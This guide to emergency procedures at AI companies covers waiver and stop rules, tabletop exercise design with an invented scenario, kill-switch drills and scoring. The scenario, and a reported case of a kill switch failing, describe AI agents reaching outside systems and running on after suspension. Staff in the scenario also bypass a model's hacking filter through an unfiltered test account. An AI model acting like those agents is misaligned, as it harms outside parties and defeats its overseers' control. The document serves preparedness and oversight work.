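The reviewer should be someone who neither invoked the procedure nor works for the person who did. An insider knows the systems and can start right away, while an outsider can speak more bluntly but needs time to learn how the company works. Anthropic's current rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports bar anyone who has a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. No employee could meet the first condition. Anthropic's rules for reporting violations of its policy are a closer model for an internal review, because they send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. An emergency procedure can likewise send the review to a board member when the chief executive invoked it.

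### What OpenAI and Anthropic left open

Existing clauses settle some of these points and leave people to improvise the rest during the emergency. In 2023 OpenAI made its Safety Advisory Group responsible for maintaining a fast-track process for emergencies. The two-sentence fast-track clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still matters because the company announced in May 2026 that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

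OpenAI wrote "We can request a fast track" without making clear who "we" are, so an engineer can't tell whether she may make the request herself. The advisory group's chair can make any final decision the group needs to make, which helps if the other members are asleep. But the group only advises, and OpenAI added that leaders could decide without it so that it could not "filibuster". That is a fair point about speed, since a group that can delay decisions could delay an emergency stop. But the same sentence also covers waivers, where the company may need some delay.

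The board's power to reverse a decision also works better for decisions to stop a model than for decisions to keep it running. Directors who meet on Monday can restore a model that someone switched off for no good reason, but they can't recover passwords stolen while a model was left on. They may also have little information to review, because OpenAI promised to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning but didn't make clear what record there would be if the leaders acted without the group. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so it has a chance to fill these gaps.

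Anthropic's May 2025 clause on interim measures, which it replaced in February 2026, settled more. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both had to approve any substitute safeguard, could approve only one that gave the same assurance, and would share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If no substitute was good enough, the company would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. But the clause named no deputies and set no deadline for replacing the substitute with the full safeguard. It also didn't specify who, other than the two approvers, would check that the substitute gave the same assurance. A footnote left ambiguous wording to the judgement of the officer "or" the chief executive, without specifying whose judgement would prevail if they disagreed.

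The largest waiver in either company's rules was also the least detailed. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that in a "situation of extreme emergency" it could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions as an emergency response". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

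Those two conditions were worth having, but Anthropic didn't say which restrictions it might loosen, for how long, or what it would do if the governments it consulted disagreed. The exception appeared under the rules for updating the policy, which required board approval after consultation with the trust. It is unclear whether loosening restrictions in an emergency required the same steps.

By May 2025, a footnote about competitors had replaced the exception in that part of the policy. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This condition was much easier to meet than an imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic no longer had to consult governments beforehand. Anthropic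 didn't mention the replacement among the notable changes it listed for its October 2024 rewrite, or in its notes on the two updates that followed.

The 2026 policy has no emergency exception in its governance rules, but it has less need of one because Anthropic no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers do. The company now considers reckless competitors in its ordinary risk reports, and the board and the trust must approve if that argument is a significant part of its reasoning. Requiring their approval is a better check than a vague promise of consultation, but they would still need a way to vote quickly, which the policy doesn't provide. Anthropic may have dealt with this in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers incident response, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*.

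Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), leaves the approval of response plans to appropriate bodies such as two safety councils "and/or" a compliance council. This is fine for plans that a council can approve months ahead, but in an emergency at night, somebody would have to work out which council to call. Companies that want a template can use the *Safety Security Framework* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The template follows the EU code and has a section on readiness for serious incidents.

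### When an override becomes routine

Hospitals face a similar design problem with patient records. Doctors and nurses can normally open only the records of patients in their care, but emergency treatment of an unconscious patient can't wait for an administrator to grant access. Many record systems therefore include a "break-the-glass" function, named after the pane over a fire alarm. A doctor can override the block by giving a reason, and the system logs the override.

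Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, examined a month of logs from a Norwegian hospital record system with an override of this kind. More than four in ten users used the override that month, on more than half of the patients whose records staff opened. They concluded that the override was too common to count as an exception. The log was also too long to check for misuse, and the reasons recorded in it, which staff could pick from a ready-made list, gave too little information.

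The ordinary access rules probably didn't fit the way the hospitals worked, and staff used the override to get through a normal day, so their frequent use of it isn't evidence of mass snooping. The study had no comparison group with a more demanding override, so it can't show how much of the use came from the override being easy. But it does show that logging alone won't keep overrides rare, even when everyone knows that the system is recording them.

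An AI company will have far fewer overrides, and a reviewer could read every entry, but the temptation is much the same. A release team that waives the two-day review once, without anything going wrong, has a precedent for next time. Counting waivers helps the company notice a pattern. If staff waive the same review three times in a quarter, the company should find out whether the review is too slow or the team is too impatient, and change the ordinary rule if the review is too slow. If stops are frequent, the company should look for the fault that keeps triggering them before it makes stopping any harder.

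## Designing the exercise, with a worked example

Once a company has a written emergency procedure, it can design an exercise that people could fail. The planners should decide what they want to find out before they choose an emergency, as FEMA recommends. Otherwise, participants can spend an afternoon on a dramatic scenario without testing any of the procedure's rules. Security researcher Brian Donohue told IT Brew that people who hold a tabletop without a clear plan end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons".

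### An objective that can fail

A useful objective is "The duty officer suspends tool access within 15 minutes, without calling the chief executive." It specifies one person, one action and a time limit, and it rules out the most likely mistake. An evaluator with a clock and a call log can tell whether the officer met it. "Staff improve their awareness of roles" is much less useful, because no result would count as a failure.

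In FEMA's example, city staff are expected to send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it, in line with a specific annex of the city's emergency plan. Citing the annex is good practice because the evaluator then knows which text to check. But "staff" is too vague for a company that wants to know who acts. If four people each wait for one of the others, the alert goes out late and no one person is responsible for the delay.

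The time limit should depend on how fast the harm grows. Suppose runaway agents could damage an outside system beyond easy repair in about half an hour. A limit of 15 minutes would leave about 15 more minutes to try something else if the first switch fails. A limit based on last year's performance would show only whether the team had become slower since then.

Planners learn most from objectives whose outcome they can't predict. Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the technology company Booz Allen, gave Hurley a sample objective for technical teams that includes "identifying ad hoc or improvised actions". An AI company needs a similar objective, but evaluators can recognise an improvised action only if they know what the procedure allows. Four objectives are plenty for a half-day exercise.

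### Who should play

The right players are the people who would handle the real emergency. Senior decision-makers show how they would use their own authority, and they can change the procedure the next day if it fails. But they are hard to schedule, and junior staff tend to wait for them to speak. Deputies are more likely to be in charge when something goes wrong at night, and they usually have less practice. If only deputies play, the chief executive may later overrule a procedure he or she has never seen work.

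Over a year, a company's exercises should include both the chief executive and the deputy. If the company can hold only one session, the deputy should play while the chief executive is unreachable, because people are especially likely to improvise when authority has to pass to someone else. The chief executive can join the discussion afterwards.

Grance and colleagues recommend separate tabletops for senior and operational staff, followed by a joint one to test how the two groups work together. Separate sessions let engineers make mistakes without their managers watching, but only a joint session can test whether an engineer's first call reaches an executive who knows how to respond.

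Planners can usually tell from the discussion when they have chosen the wrong players. If someone says "I suppose the general counsel would object", the general counsel should have been there. *AgentBnB* (2025), which presents a browser-based tabletop exercise, lists a related problem, where one participant has to play the technical lead, the lawyer and the executive. One person can't easily disagree with herself, so the conflict between those roles never comes up. But if one employee actually holds two posts at night, the planners should have her play both.

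Having participants play their superiors also has limits. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the three FlowGPT sessions, in which 15 to 20 senior officials acted as Cabinet members. Officials know a lot about how ministers think, so this is a reasonable way to explore policy. But a company that wants to know whether its own head of safety would refuse a request needs that person to take part in the exercise.

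Exercise staff can play outsiders such as a regulator, a customer or a reporter. This is easier than inviting them, but it won't test whether the company has the regulator's correct phone number. The US government's first AI tabletop, in June 2024, included officials from OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the exercise helped the government and the companies learn whom to contact.

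### Whether to announce it

Grance and colleagues advise planners to send written invitations as early as possible. Advance notice improves attendance and gives people time to read the procedure. But it also makes the results look better than they should, because the engineer arrives with the right page open, and she is unlikely to have it in front of her in a real emergency on a Friday night.

An unannounced exercise shows whether people answer their phones, but a lawyer who thinks the emergency is real may notify a regulator, and an engineer may cut off paying customers. If half the players are unavailable, the others have to guess what the missing people would do. Staff who have been through several surprise tests may also assume that a real alarm is another test.

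A sensible compromise is to announce the date of the tabletop, keep the scenario secret, and test separately whether people can be reached by phone. Grance and colleagues give the example of checking whether a chain of calls reaches everyone within a set time. A surprise call on a Friday night can test this in ten minutes, and it needs no invented emergency if the caller asks only whether the person on duty could get to a laptop.

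FEMA advises planners to label every message as part of an exercise and to agree beforehand on how to halt or postpone the session if a real emergency occurs. An AI company should also leave someone outside the exercise to watch alerts from its real agents, since nobody will be monitoring them if all the security staff are taking part.

### Scenario, injects and facilitator

Players need to believe that the emergency could happen to them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests exercises on model theft, attacks through malicious inputs and compromised training systems, because existing incident response models don't fit the risks of the most advanced AI. A company's own near misses are often a better source of scenarios, because nobody can call them impossible. Since the Hugging Face incident, a scenario about internal agents reaching outside systems is also easy to justify.

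The scenario should be short. According to Grance and colleagues, players who get a long, detailed story often spend more time dissecting it than working on the objectives. If players argue for half an hour about whether the agents could have done what the scenario describes, the planners need a simpler story or a technical adviser who can settle the facts quickly. The scenario was probably too easy if players agree on everything within ten minutes.

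Players don't need to know how the agents reached the outside systems. The engineer faces the same decision whatever the route, and a written description of a working method could be dangerous if it leaked.

Each inject should force somebody to make a decision. If a player would do nothing differently after receiving an inject, the planner should delete it. FEMA's master list gives each inject's time, sender, recipient, channel and exact message, along with the response the planners expect and the objective the inject serves. Writing down the expected response beforehand makes it harder for evaluators to lower the standard to match what the players did.

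If a player doesn't take the expected action, the facilitator may need a contingency inject, a spare message that gives the player another chance. Without one, a single early mistake could make the rest of the session useless. The evaluator should record the missed action before the facilitator sends the spare message, because any later success will have come with help.

*AgentBnB* also warns that fixed scripts make exercises predictable and reduce the sense of urgency. Planners can prepare two versions of a later inject, one for a team that has stopped the agents and one for a team that hasn't. More versions would make the session more realistic but harder to compare with the next one.

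The facilitator has to be willing to interrupt a vice-president. An outsider may find this easier, but an insider is more likely to notice when a player describes a switch that doesn't exist, so the company can pair an outside facilitator with an inside technical adviser. Neither should have written the procedure, because people tend to defend what they wrote. Grance and colleagues also assign a separate person to take notes.

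Facilitators often spoil a test by being helpful. At a decision point, they might ask "Shouldn't you call the deputy?", which gives away the answer, instead of "What do you do now?" If players keep looking at the facilitator before they answer, the facilitator has probably been helping too much.

### Creating the pressure to improvise

People have little reason to depart from the procedure when everyone is available, the evidence is clear and nothing is at stake, so the planners have to add pressures that would tempt them to. A discussion can only partly imitate each of the pressures below.

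| Pressure | How planners create it | What a discussion can imitate | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing people | A key person doesn't answer | The search for the next person with authority | Whether real phones wake people up |
| Conflicting evidence | Two credible colleagues disagree | The argument over how much evidence is enough | The everyday assumption that nothing is wrong |
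| Launch date | Customers already know the date | The argument over the cost of delay | A bonus or a job that depends on the launch |
| Senior person asking for an exception | A real executive asks in person | Whether the players know the rule and can say no | How the executive treats them a month later |
| Failed tool | The facilitator announces that a switch hasn't worked | The choice of what to try next | Whether the real switch works |
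| Reporting clock | A visible clock runs during the session | The choice of who reports, and what they can say yet | Writing the report while tired and busy |

Planners can easily simulate a key person's absence. Betsy Soehren Jones, who leads exercises for energy companies, told Hurley about injects such as a chief information officer stuck in an elevator. The planners should remove the person the others rely on most, without warning, and see how long the others keep trying to reach that person.

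Giving players conflicting evidence tests whether they trust the written trigger. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. Shamir and colleagues found that officials without clear triggers spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the fictional developer's possibly biased account of its own model's risks. Security staff at an AI company may similarly depend on the team that built the agents, so a member of that team is a good choice to give the reassuring explanation.

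A tabletop can't reproduce the ordinary doubt about whether an alert is serious, because the players know they wouldn't have been invited to discuss a harmless one. In real work, an evening alert is usually harmless, and the tired engineer who sees it knows that. Planners can reduce this problem by occasionally writing a scenario in which nothing was wrong. The players can then discuss whether stopping the agents was still the right decision, given what they knew at the time.

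A request from a senior person works best if the real executive makes it, because most people find it easier to refuse a facilitator who is reading from a card. Planners should also give the executive good arguments. Even so, the head of safety knows that the executive is following instructions and won't hold a refusal against her at the next budget meeting. Her refusal in the exercise therefore shows that she knows the rule, but is weaker evidence that she would enforce it when doing so could hurt her.

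If the scenario includes a failed tool, the planners have to guess which tool will fail. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions, without details, a startup that paused testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. A facilitator can tell the players that their switch has failed too, and watch what they try next. Finding out whether the real switch would fail requires testing it.

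### An invented example: Friday at 22.40

The company, its staff and the events in this example are invented. The company has 900 employees and sells access to an AI model. Its engineers use a few hundred internal agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents and the service it sells to customers share a gateway, the software that connects the model to those tools. A hospital uses the service to assign beds. The hospital can switch to a standby service, which runs an older model through a separate gateway.

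The chief executive boarded a flight at 21.00 on Friday and will land at noon on Saturday. A new version of the model is due for release at 9.00 on Tuesday. The company follows the sample procedure from the previous section, with two additions. Staff must save the logs before they repair anything, and public statements may include only facts from the log.

The exercise has four objectives:

- The engineer on duty suspends the agents' tool access within 15 minutes, without calling the chief executive.
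- The chief operating officer takes over if the chief executive hasn't answered within ten minutes.
- Nobody sets a safeguard aside without a valid reason, two signatures and a log entry.
- The lawyer on duty starts the first report to regulators the same night.

The 11 players are the chief operating officer, the engineer on duty, the engineer who relieves her on Saturday, the security officer on call, the lawyer on duty, a vice-president for product, a board member, and the heads of security, safety, customer support and communications. The head of safety reports to the board, so his signature is independent of the chief operating officer's. A facilitator, a note-taker and a third person who plays all the outsiders run the session.

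The four hours begin with a 15-minute briefing. The players then spend 75 minutes on the events of Friday night, with a wall clock running in real time. After a ten-minute break, they spend 90 minutes on Saturday's events, with jumps in time between injects. The last 50 minutes are for discussing what happened. This gives each player about 15 minutes of speaking time if they share it equally.

The table sets out the ten injects, with the 14 decision points numbered in brackets. Players see only the messages.

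| Time | Inject | Who must act | What the procedure requires | Tempting shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fri 22.40 | Monitoring shows internal agents sending traffic to outside systems | Engineer on duty | (1) Suspend the agents' tool access by 22.55, without calling the chief executive. (2) Log the stop within 15 minutes of acting | Call the chief executive, or watch the traffic for another hour |
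| Fri 22.50 | A colleague writes that the traffic is probably his own test | Security officer | (3) Insist on the stop until a record confirms the test | Take his word for it and close the alert |
| Fri 23.05 | The control screen lists the agents as suspended, but the traffic continues | Security officer | (4) Close the shared gateway by 23.15, which also cuts off customers | Trust the screen, or wait for the engineer who built it |
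| Fri 23.20 | The hospital calls because it can't assign beds | Head of customer support | (5) Move the hospital to the standby service | Reopen the gateway "just for the hospital" |
| Fri 23.35 | Investigators want a model to analyse the traffic, but its filter on hacking requests refuses. The chief executive doesn't answer | Chief operating officer; head of safety | (6) The chief operating officer takes over at 23.45. (7) The head of safety signs only a waiver that covers named accounts, ends within 24 hours and is already in the log | Borrow an unfiltered test account and mention it on Monday |
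| Sat 00.30 | Another company writes that its systems crashed after connections from this one | Lawyer; head of security | (8) The lawyer records when the company learned of the incident and starts the first report. (9) The head of security has staff save the logs before any repair | Wait until Monday to report, and rebuild the machines immediately |
| Sat 07.45 | A reporter asks whether the agents attacked another company | Head of communications | (10) Confirm the stop and give a time for the next update, without guessing at the cause | Call it a routine test |
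| Sat 08.10 | The chief executive writes from the plane that it sounds like a false alarm and wants everything back on | Relief engineer | (11) Keep the gateway closed unless the head of safety also signs | Obey the chief executive |
| Sat 10.00 | The vice-president asks to skip the two-day safety review so that Tuesday's release can go ahead | Head of safety; chief operating officer | (12) The head of safety refuses, because a launch date isn't a valid reason. (13) The chief operating officer decides by 10.40 whether to extend the stop | Release on Tuesday and review the model afterwards |
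| Sat 11.30 | A colleague suggests that the chief operating officer review the night's overrides, since she knows the facts | Board member | (14) Appoint a reviewer who didn't invoke any of them | Accept the suggestion to save time |

The planners have to settle the facts of the scenario before the session. The colleague who writes at 22.50 did run a test, but it ended on Thursday, so he is honestly mistaken. If the planners haven't decided this, a facilitator who is questioned may invent an answer that accidentally makes the stop look foolish.

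Friday night mainly tests stopping overrides. The engineer acts alone at first, then the security officer has to choose a larger stop that hurts customers. The hospital's call makes that choice unpleasant, as it should. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio similarly warned that businesses could have their work disrupted overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. Support staff who know about the standby can help the hospital without reopening the gateway, but those who don't will probably argue for an exception.

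The exercise includes one waiver that the procedure allows and one that it forbids. At 23.35 the filter is slowing the investigation of a live incident, which is a valid reason to waive it for a few people. The head of safety could still refuse if he thought the risk too high, and an evaluator should accept that. A team that has learned to refuse every waiver would pass the test on Saturday morning but might leave its investigators without a tool they need.

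The vice-president gets a private card with the planners' strongest case for a waiver. Engineers have repaired the new version, which will be ready on Sunday evening, so a two-day review would end on Tuesday evening, several hours after the planned release. On the card, the planners suggest arguing that the repaired version is safer than the old one, so every day of delay puts customers at risk. This sounds like a valid reason under the procedure, which allows a waiver when a safeguard is making a danger worse.

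The argument fails because the gateway is closed. The agents can't reach outside systems through it during the review, so the delay costs the company money without increasing the danger. The head of safety has to work this out while the vice-president sits across the table. If he only says "rules are rules", he refuses the waiver but may struggle on a day when the argument is slightly better. The vice-president has no decision point of his own, since his job is to make the others' decisions harder.

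The chief executive's message at 08.10 tests how the relief engineer responds to a disguised request for a waiver, since even the chief executive needs a second signature to restart a stopped system. The engineer is new to the incident and may not realise this. He also has a written instruction from the head of the company, which he could show to anyone who blamed him later.

Several of the other shortcuts come from wanting an explanation too soon. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early proposal that invites criticism, recommends that staff preserve evidence before interpreting it and keep what they observed separate from what they infer. A company has commercial and reputational reasons to offer an explanation sooner. Calling the traffic a "routine test" at 07.45 would reassure the reporter, but the company would have to retract the statement if the other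 firm's crash turned out to be connected.

Some injects depend on earlier choices. If the security officer doesn't close the gateway, the hospital has no reason to call at 23.20. The facilitator then needs a contingency inject, such as an angry message from the other company at 23.15, to give the officer another chance. Once he closes it, the hospital can call a few minutes late and the session can continue as planned.

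The planners may also find a fault in the procedure while writing the table. The procedure requires executives to tell the board about a waiver on the same day, but if they sign this one at 23.50, they have only ten minutes to do so. Changing the rule to "within 12 hours" fixes this before the exercise starts. A careful reader could have found the fault without an exercise, but people tend to notice such faults only when they put real times next to the rules.

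### Pressing the switch

A drill on a test system shows whether the engineer can cut the agents' tool access the way she described in the tabletop. The company should hold the drill within about two weeks, while people still remember what they said. Grance and colleagues also put discussion before hands-on exercises, partly so that people know their roles first. A tabletop that assumes a working switch wastes time if there isn't one, which is a reason to run the drill first, but a quick technical check before the tabletop would avoid that problem.

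Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation checks that agents have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. It recommends testing agents while they work as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group does together. For the invented company, the drill could work like this:

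1. Engineers set up a sealed copy of the system, with no customer data and no connection to the outside world, and give a group of agents harmless work such as sorting files.
2. The engineer on duty gets an alert at a time she doesn't know in advance. She uses her own account and laptop, from home if that is where she would normally be.
3. An observer times the gap between her decision and the agents' last action. The observer takes the second time from the gateway's own records, since the control screen could be wrong.
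4. The observer keeps watching for an hour in case a scheduled job starts the agents again.
5. The relief engineer tries to restart the system with one signature. The system should refuse.

The drill can change the result of the tabletop. Suppose the engineer took eight minutes to decide at the table and said that cutting access would take one more, for a total well within the 15-minute limit. If the drill shows that cutting access takes nine minutes, the total is 17, and the company would have missed its objective on Friday night even though everyone made the right decision.

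The same test system can show whether a waiver ends when it should. Engineers waive the filter for ten minutes and check that it comes back automatically, since a written expiry time is of little use if somebody has to remember it. They should also move a test customer to the standby service, because the plan for the hospital depends on a switch that perhaps nobody has used for a year.

A copy never quite matches the live system. Its permissions may differ, and a gateway that closes quickly with 20 agents may be slower with several hundred. Grance and colleagues prefer tests on the systems an organisation uses every day, where feasible. When the switch could cut off a hospital, it is better to start with a copy, then stop a small part of the live system at a quiet hour after warning affected customers.

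The drill tests the engineer's judgement less than the tabletop does, because she knows the agents are only sorting files and has no reason to hesitate before pressing the switch. The surprise phone call, the discussion and the drill each cover part of what she would have to do in a real emergency. A company can later combine them in a functional exercise, in which she gets the call at home, decides under time pressure and presses the switch on the test system while a real vice-president asks her by phone to wait.

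## Scoring the exercise and fixing what failed

Exercise scores are useful for finding faults in a procedure but are poor evidence that a team has improved. A half-day session produces only a dozen or so decisions, and few companies will run enough sessions for the totals to be a reliable measure of improvement. But every missed deadline or skipped signature has a cause, which someone can start investigating the next day.

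### What observers record

The observers should choose their measures before the session, just as the planners set the expected responses in advance. CYGNVS, which sells an incident-handling platform, gives similar advice in a paper that Hurley cites, and suggests measuring response times and whether staff escalated to the right people. The table lists six measures and the invented company's results from the Friday exercise.

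| Measure | How observers get it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to invocation | From the first alert until someone with authority declares an emergency | 38 minutes (target 15) |
| Time to containment | From the first alert until the harmful activity stops, whatever the players believe | 47 minutes |
| Decisions that followed the procedure | The right person made the required choice on time | 9 of 14 (64%) |
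| Recorded departures | The player declared and explained the step in the log at the time | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Bypasses | A skipped safeguard or decision-maker appears in the observers' notes but not in the log | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Fixes finished by their due date | Someone other than the person responsible checks each one | 4 of 6 |

Two observers with synchronized clocks are enough for 11 players. They should write down what is said and when, such as "23.48, head of security: use the test account", and leave judgements like "poor discipline" for later. Each observer then scores the 14 decision points alone before they compare scores. If they disagree about whether a choice followed the procedure, the procedure is probably unclear at that point.

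An exercise lets observers count bypasses, which normally go unrecorded. The observers also need a separate heading for a player who is late and doesn't mention it, since lateness alone doesn't skip a reviewer. (None of the 14 decisions in the example falls under it.)

A questionnaire is easier than any of this, but players' satisfaction and confidence are poor substitutes. People can enjoy a session because the facilitator was funny or everyone agreed. A demanding exercise may leave them less confident but better prepared, because they learned that a switch can fail. A player who borrowed a test account without permission may be pleased with how quickly he solved the problem. Organisers can still use a questionnaire to find out whether junior staff felt able to speak. To learn what players know, they should ask questions with a right answer, such as who must sign before a stopped system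 restarts.

### The invented company's score

The colleague who thought the traffic was his own test delayed the stop. The security officer gave him until 23.15 to find a record of the test, and the engineer on duty agreed to wait past her 22.55 deadline. Both wrote their reasons in the log. No record turned up, so the engineer declared an emergency and suspended the agents at 23.18. The facilitator then revealed that the switch hadn't worked, and the security officer closed the gateway at 23.27.

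The observers scored two recorded departures, one for the engineer and one for the officer. A recorded departure can still be a bad decision. Containment took 47 minutes, and the planners had assumed that runaway agents could do lasting damage in about 30.

Even a team that made no mistakes would have been too slow, because the planners had scheduled the news about the switch for 23.05 and allowed ten minutes to close the gateway, which adds up to 35 minutes. The company therefore needs an automatic check that the traffic has stopped, because waiting for somebody to notice takes too long.

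The third recorded departure was more sensible. Saving every log before starting repairs would have taken until Sunday, so the head of security wrote that his staff would save only the logs of machines that had contacted the other company and let engineers rebuild the rest of the machines.

One bypass came at 23.48, when the head of security told investigators to borrow an unfiltered test account. Nobody had signed a waiver, and nobody logged the decision. The observers recorded the bypass at the point where the head of safety should have decided. He did nothing wrong, since nobody had asked him. The other bypass came at 08.14 on Saturday, when the relief engineer reopened the gateway on the chief executive's order, without the head of safety's signature or a log entry. The facilitator then restarted the traffic so that somebody would close the gateway and the session could continue.

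The players followed the procedure in the other nine decisions, including those about the hospital's call and the vice-president's request to skip the safety review. In a score of 64%, a late suspension counts the same as reopening the gateway to runaway agents, so the company should read the list of bypasses before looking at any percentage.

### Why the players bypassed the procedure

People bypass a rule because they don't know it, can't follow it in the time they have, or don't want to. An observer can usually find out which by talking to the player alone within a day or two of the exercise.

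When the observer asked the relief engineer who had to sign, he answered correctly. He knew the rule but hadn't wanted to argue with the chief executive, so more training would only teach him something he already knew. He needs software that blocks a restart with only one signature, and a standard reply, approved by the chief executive, for referring such requests to the head of safety. If he had thought the chief executive's word was enough, the right fix would have been to put the rule on the restart screen and in the shift handover notes.

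The head of security also knew the rule, but it was unworkable because a waiver has to name the accounts it covers and nobody on the night shift could look up the names. The company can fix this by preparing two investigation accounts in advance. Switching them on would require both signatures, and they would expire after 24 hours.

Those accounts won't fix everything, because he could have written a log entry in a minute and chose not to. He told the observer he had planned to mention it on Monday. Most people dislike recording that they are breaking a rule, and they will dislike it more if the last person who did so got into trouble.

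Training helps only when people didn't know the rule, but companies are likely to choose it whatever caused the failure, because it is cheap and offends nobody.

### Writing the after-action report

The after-action report should describe the bypasses first, then the timeline and the fixes. Each fix needs a person, a date and a test that could show it hasn't worked. "Improve communication" has no such test, so nobody could tell whether it was finished. The invented company's list of fixes looks like this.

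| Problem | Fix | Responsible | Due | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The security officer waited for proof of a test | A searchable register of planned tests | Head of security | 30 days | An officer on night duty finds an entry within two minutes |
| Nobody noticed that the switch had failed | An alarm if traffic continues a minute after a suspension | Head of engineering | 60 days | A drill with a switch that fails on purpose |
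| Investigators borrowed a test account | Two prepared investigation accounts | Head of safety | 60 days | Both accounts expire on time in a drill |
| One person could restart the system | Software that requires two signatures | Head of engineering | 90 days | The relief engineer tries alone and fails |
| The relief engineer didn't want to refuse the chief executive | A standard reply that passes on restart requests | Chief executive | 14 days | He sends a test request and gets the reply |
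| Saving every log took too long | A rule on which logs to save first | Head of security | 30 days | Staff save them within an hour |

The company finished four of the six fixes on time. The alarm and the restart software were late because the engineers were busy with the next release. Such conflicts are common, and the head of engineering can't settle them alone, so a board member should receive the list of overdue fixes. The list should show how late each one is. Otherwise a manager can improve the on-time rate by finishing the easy fixes and leaving the software for next year.

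### What a repeat can show

Six months later the company runs another exercise, with a new story but similar pressures. This time the observers count one bypass in 14 decisions. The chief executive may want to tell the board that the company has halved its bypasses.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, shows how weak that claim is. The 28 decisions across the two exercises included three bypasses, two in the first exercise and one in the repeat. If each decision was equally likely to be a bypass, chance alone would always divide the three at least this unevenly (p = 1.0), because two and one is the most even split possible. Even with no bypasses in the repeat, the p-value would have been about 0.48. With none in the repeat, the first exercise would have needed at least five bypasses for the p-value to fall below the customary 0.05.

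The test also overstates the evidence by treating the decisions as independent. On Friday night, the officer's willingness to wait produced two departures, one for him and one for the engineer. One persuasive colleague can affect half a session in this way, so 14 decisions by one team provide less information than 14 by separate teams.

Planners can't make the two sessions equally hard. Players remember a reused story, and a new one may be easier. But planners can keep a few situations the same, such as a senior person ordering a restart, and change everything else.

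The details of the remaining bypass are more useful than the count. If another engineer restarted the system on one signature while the new software was still overdue, the company knows that the standard reply wasn't enough and can decide what to finish first without statistics.

A long clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the company holds 12 exercises over six years without a bypass. At 95% confidence, the true chance of a bypass in any one exercise could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%, because at that rate 12 clean exercises in a row would happen about once in 20 tries. Bringing the limit below 5% would take 59 clean exercises, or almost 30 years at two a year. The limit also applies only to events that resemble the exercises, and a real emergency with somebody's job at stake may not resemble them.

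### How US nuclear plants score drills

Nuclear plants in the United States have had a common drill score since 2000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it to decide how closely to watch each plant. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the score, called the drill and exercise performance indicator, covers three tasks: classifying the emergency, notifying outside authorities, and recommending how to protect the public. It is the percentage of these tasks that staff completed both on time and accurately over the previous eight quarters, in real emergencies as well as drills.

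A plant that scores at least 90% is "green" and corrects its own problems. A plant below 90% is "white" and can expect more oversight, and one below 70% is "yellow", which requires the NRC to act. Drills have no "red" band because the NRC had no risk data linking a poor drill score to a need to shut the plant down.

The NRC based the 90% threshold on inspection reports from exercises between 1994 and 1997, which covered an estimated 1,410 opportunities and 51 failures, a success rate of 96%. It assumed that staff had succeeded wherever inspectors reported no problem, so the real rate may have been lower. It then subtracted 9.7 percentage points to allow for normal variation and rounded up, conceding that its use of the standard deviation might not be mathematically rigorous. By the usual formula, chance would move the score of a plant with 120 opportunities in two years by less than two points.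 Such a plant can fail 12 times and stay green, although the 1990s average would predict about four failures.

The NRC recognised several ways for a plant to score well without being ready. The same team could take part every year, after coaching through "dress rehearsals" that didn't count. A plant with a falling score could schedule more drills. For example, 12 failures in 100 opportunities give a score of 88%, but 40 more successes raise it to 91%. The NRC considered limiting the number of opportunities but decided that extra practice was worth encouraging. This is reasonable if the extra drills are as hard as the ones the plant failed.

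Two other rules make the score harder to manipulate. Under the NRC's counting guidance, plants can't remove opportunities from the count because of poor performance. A companion indicator measures the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the past two years, with a threshold of 80%. Some inspectors thought that threshold was too lenient to mean much.

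Even a simple count needs constant interpretation. The NRC's *Archived FAQs* include rulings on whether automated notifications count and on emergencies for which a plant later withdrew its notification. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed letting plants ignore mistakes in parts of the notification form that authorities didn't need for their decisions (NEI, 2018). An AI company should decide beforehand which entries matter, because it will face the same argument when someone logs a waiver correctly but omits its end date.

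NEI's draft *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023) instead counts unmet objectives over two years and allows a green plant only one. Plants couldn't offset failures with extra successes, but every additional drill would be another chance to fail, so they might hold fewer. One of the objectives is to improvise repairs in good time when the procedures aren't sufficient. This is useful because a score based only on following the procedure penalises a team for departing from it when the procedure is wrong.

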